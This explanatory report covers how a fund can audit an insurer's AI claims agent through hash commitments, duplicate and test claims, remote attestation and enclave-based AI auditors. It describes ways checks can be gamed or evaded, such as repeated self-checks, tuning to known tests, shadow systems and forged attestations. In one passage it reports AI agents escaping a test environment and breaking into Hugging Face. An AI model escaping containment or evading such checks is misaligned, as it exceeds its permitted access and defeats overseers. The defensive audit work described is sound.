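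One remedy is to commit to the rules publicly before the work starts. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes this for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) for the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software, and stores it in a public log. The list doesn't reveal the rules, but an auditor can later use it to tell whether they changed. An insurer could include its divergence limit and number of runs in a similar list. It would have to hash the limit together with a long, secret random number. Otherwise, anyone could find the limit by hashing every plausible percentage.

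### What outsiders can test on their own

The fund that pays out on the insurer's figures could mix test claims in with the real ones. It should first get the insurer's general agreement to this, since an invented claim may otherwise count as fraud, but the insurer shouldn't know which claims are tests.

The simplest test is to submit duplicate claims without marking them as duplicates. If the fund submitted all 1,000 pay-or-refuse claims twice, about 3 pairs of released decisions would contradict each other under the honest three-run check, compared with about 50 if the insurer repeated the check until it passed. With just 100 randomly chosen duplicates, the chance of at least one contradiction would be about 27% under the honest check and more than 99% if the insurer repeated it until it passed.

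Like the insurer's own reruns, duplicates cannot reveal errors that recur every time. The 50 contradictory pairs prove that at least 50 of the 2,000 decisions (2.5%) are wrong, but the true figure is 10%. Duplicates therefore give a minimum error rate but not a maximum.

Two submissions of the same claim can also get the same answer because the insurer reuses the first result. An insurer may store finished results to save computation or to catch customers who claim twice. Every pair then matches, however consistent the agent is. Changing the name and reference number avoids this if the system looks for identical files, but not if it compares the damage, the policy and the amounts.

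Outsiders, like the operator, can expose some stable errors by slightly changing a case, but only if the change affects the part the agent gets wrong. In the storm claim, if the fund adds $500 to the house invoice, the payout should rise by $500. The faulty agent's payout does rise from $10,000 to $10,500, so this test misses the error. If the fund instead assigns all $12,000 of damage to the house, the payout should stay the same, but it rises by $1,000. Someone has to think of this second test to find the error. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, raise this as a general problem with audits limited to inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.

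Test cases with known answers catch errors that repeat across runs, provided there are enough cases and they resemble the live claims. The cases must also look ordinary. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Each case also becomes less useful after its first use, because the operator then has a readable copy of it.

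Even with a perfect set of known cases, the fund cannot tell what share of errors the checks miss. A 3% error rate among released amounts could come from an excellent agent without any checks, or from a mediocre one whose checks catch most errors. Casper and colleagues also note that an auditor working from the outside cannot study the parts of a system separately.

### When outputs are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing systems from the outside. It treats querying a system and seeing its outputs as the minimum access for an informative audit, and argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. They do so only if the operator returns the system's actual outputs.

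In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access is needed to detect a developer who misreports a model's answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the answer to a different input. To make the substitute plausible, they took it from a nearby input with the opposite answer and similar confidence. A second program then tried to tell honest answers from substituted ones. When it had only the query and the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, even with 1,400 queries per classifier. Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the classifier's internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more.

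In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups on average. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest auditing programs, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers explain that the outputs already contain the information this audit needs.

The fund can reasonably measure an insurer's error rate from outside if it has the right answers, because the error rate is also an average over outputs. Checking whether one amount came from the declared process is more like the substitution problem. This comparison extrapolates from tiny classifiers to agents, and the experiment used substitutions chosen to be hard to detect.

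### What attestation can prove

Trask and colleagues describe how remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program ran on confidential data without seeing the data. Attestation relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
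2. As the enclave starts, the system computes a hash of each layer of software it loads.
3. The outside party sends a random number. The chip signs it along with the hashes, which prevents the operator from presenting an old report.
4. The outside party compares the hashes with those of the program it expects. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, anyone can compute the expected hashes.

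This establishes which software was running, but the fund also wants to know what happened to a particular claim. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that signs each step. One signature fixes a hash of the private input, another ties the input and the model to the output, and a third ties a monitoring model to its verdict on that output. Their monitor checks for leaked secrets, but an insurer could record a self-review's verdict in the same way. Bicakci's design also includes a hash of the original submission, so a claimant could confirm that the agent received the file they sent.

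These checks do not ensure that the decision is right. Bicakci acknowledges that a poor model or a flawed set of scoring rules passes every attestation if it is applied consistently. Similarly, if a scan is missing a digit, the hash still correctly identifies that scan.

Attestation also doesn't stop an operator from repeating a check. The insurer can run the genuine program four times on one claim, get four genuine reports and show the fund only the last. A tamper-evident log reveals deleted entries, but not runs that were never logged. The program could instead register each check with an outside log before starting it, and run only after getting a receipt. The fund would then see every check that started but never reported a result. The program can't easily keep this record itself, because enclaves are often set up to retain no data between sessions to protect privacy.

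Attestation can help verify a claimed miss rate if someone supplies test cases. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a model provider and an auditor load an encrypted model and an encrypted test into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the score in a log, signed together with hashes of the model and the test. Users can later confirm that the model answering them got that score. The fund could use the same method to confirm that the check on today's claims is the version that missed 40% of errors in an audit. It would still have to trust that the auditor's cases resemble today's claims.

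The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues could not use a graphics card and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for ordinary inference on a graphics card. Newer graphics cards support enclaves. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% for these cards and think the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review.

Their own pilot still required outsiders to trust Google. They ran confidential test prompts from the industry group MLCommons on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and believe this was the first time one organisation's closed benchmark had been run on another's proprietary frontier-class model in this way. Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code or rebuild every part of the software. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent teams try to forge attestations, bypass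 monitoring and build shadow systems. At an insurer, a shadow system could be a second process that handles awkward claims outside the enclave.

### A model as the confidential auditor

A model inside the enclave could also examine the private material and report only its conclusion. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes this for problems too unstructured for cryptographic methods. The parties agree on a model, its instructions and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the model keeps no memory afterwards. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores user data dangerously. The model reads the code and database, and may answer only yes or no.

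The model takes the place of a trusted third party, so its mistakes matter. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of 1,000 small graphs were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. It recognised only 14% of the valid colourings, its overall accuracy was 35%, and 83% of its approvals were correct. Together, these figures imply that it approved only about 8% of the invalid colourings. As a check, it would miss few invalid colourings but raise false alarms on 86% of valid ones. The model is old, and the researchers noted that it did better at writing code to test the colouring.

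*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a newer version of the idea. An AI auditor inspects private files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. The fund could ask whether any claim had more than three runs and learn almost nothing else about the files.

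Rowstron had the system compare the code of 21 published computer science projects with the papers that described them. When given a paper from a different project, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not implement the paper and had not produced its results. It also judged completeness, quality and cryptography. Those verdicts should not depend much on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did, so an AI auditor can evidently make unstable errors of its own. The test also only simulated the enclave, and it sent the material the system read to an outside model provider, which a real insurer might not be allowed to do.

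### Internal checks or an independent auditor

The best argument for relying on internal checks is that disclosure can do harm. Rules can be as sensitive as the medical reports in the files, because people change their behavior once they know the rules. Bicakci worries that applicants who know the scoring rules will write for the model instead of improving their research. A repairer who learned that claims under $2,000 are not rerun could split one invoice into two.

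But this is a reason to withhold files and rules, not error counts. The fund can learn that auditors found 9 wrong amounts in 300 without seeing a medical report or the $2,000 threshold. Very detailed statistics can still identify someone or reveal a rule, so the insurer may have to combine small groups. The insurer also has an obvious incentive to find few errors if it alone decides what counts as one.

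An independent auditor can recalculate amounts from the original documents, examine dismissed alerts and count runs that never reached the fund. Operators reply that auditors are expensive and that every additional reader could leak information. To address the security concern, Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run their analyses in a secure environment without copying the model.

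Even an auditor with access may depend on the operator's goodwill. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Such an audit can still be useful, but readers need to know the terms under which it was done.

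To estimate the residual error rate, the auditor most needs the power to choose the sample. The insurer should first hand over a fixed list of hashes for all released claims, so that it cannot correct or remove files after the draw. The auditor then needs the documents for the chosen claims and the complete log of runs and alerts. Access to the model's parameters would add little, since the errors are in the amounts.

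### What the operator should disclose

The table lists the figures the fund needs, using the audit example from the discussion of combined checks.

| Figure to disclose | Example | What it tells the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received, released without a flag, and flagged | 1,000; 559; 441 | Coverage |
| Flagged claims released later, and how staff settled them | 441, each recalculated by a person | Whether flagged errors also went out |
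| Runs started and runs reported | 3,000; 3,000 | Whether the insurer repeated checks |
| Divergence limit, and the date it took effect | 5%; before the first claim | Whether the rule changed to fit the results |
| Random audit of unflagged releases: size and errors | 300; 9 | Residual error rate |
| Random audit of flagged claims, before correction: size and errors | 100; 19 | Miss rate, together with the row above |
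| Who drew the samples and calculated the right amounts | An outside auditor, from original documents | Whether the count is independent |
| Size of the errors and the policy forms involved | Listed by form, with small groups combined | Whether errors are costly or clustered |
| Model and software versions, claim types and dates | The versions in use during the audit | Whether the figures still apply |

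The fund can use the audit of unflagged releases to estimate a residual error rate of 3%, with an upper 95% limit of about 5.2%. This estimate covers only the 559 claims that passed. If staff recalculated the other 441 correctly before releasing them, about 17 of all 1,000 amounts (1.7%) are wrong. If staff dismissed the alerts and released the agent's original amounts, about 101 (10%) are wrong.
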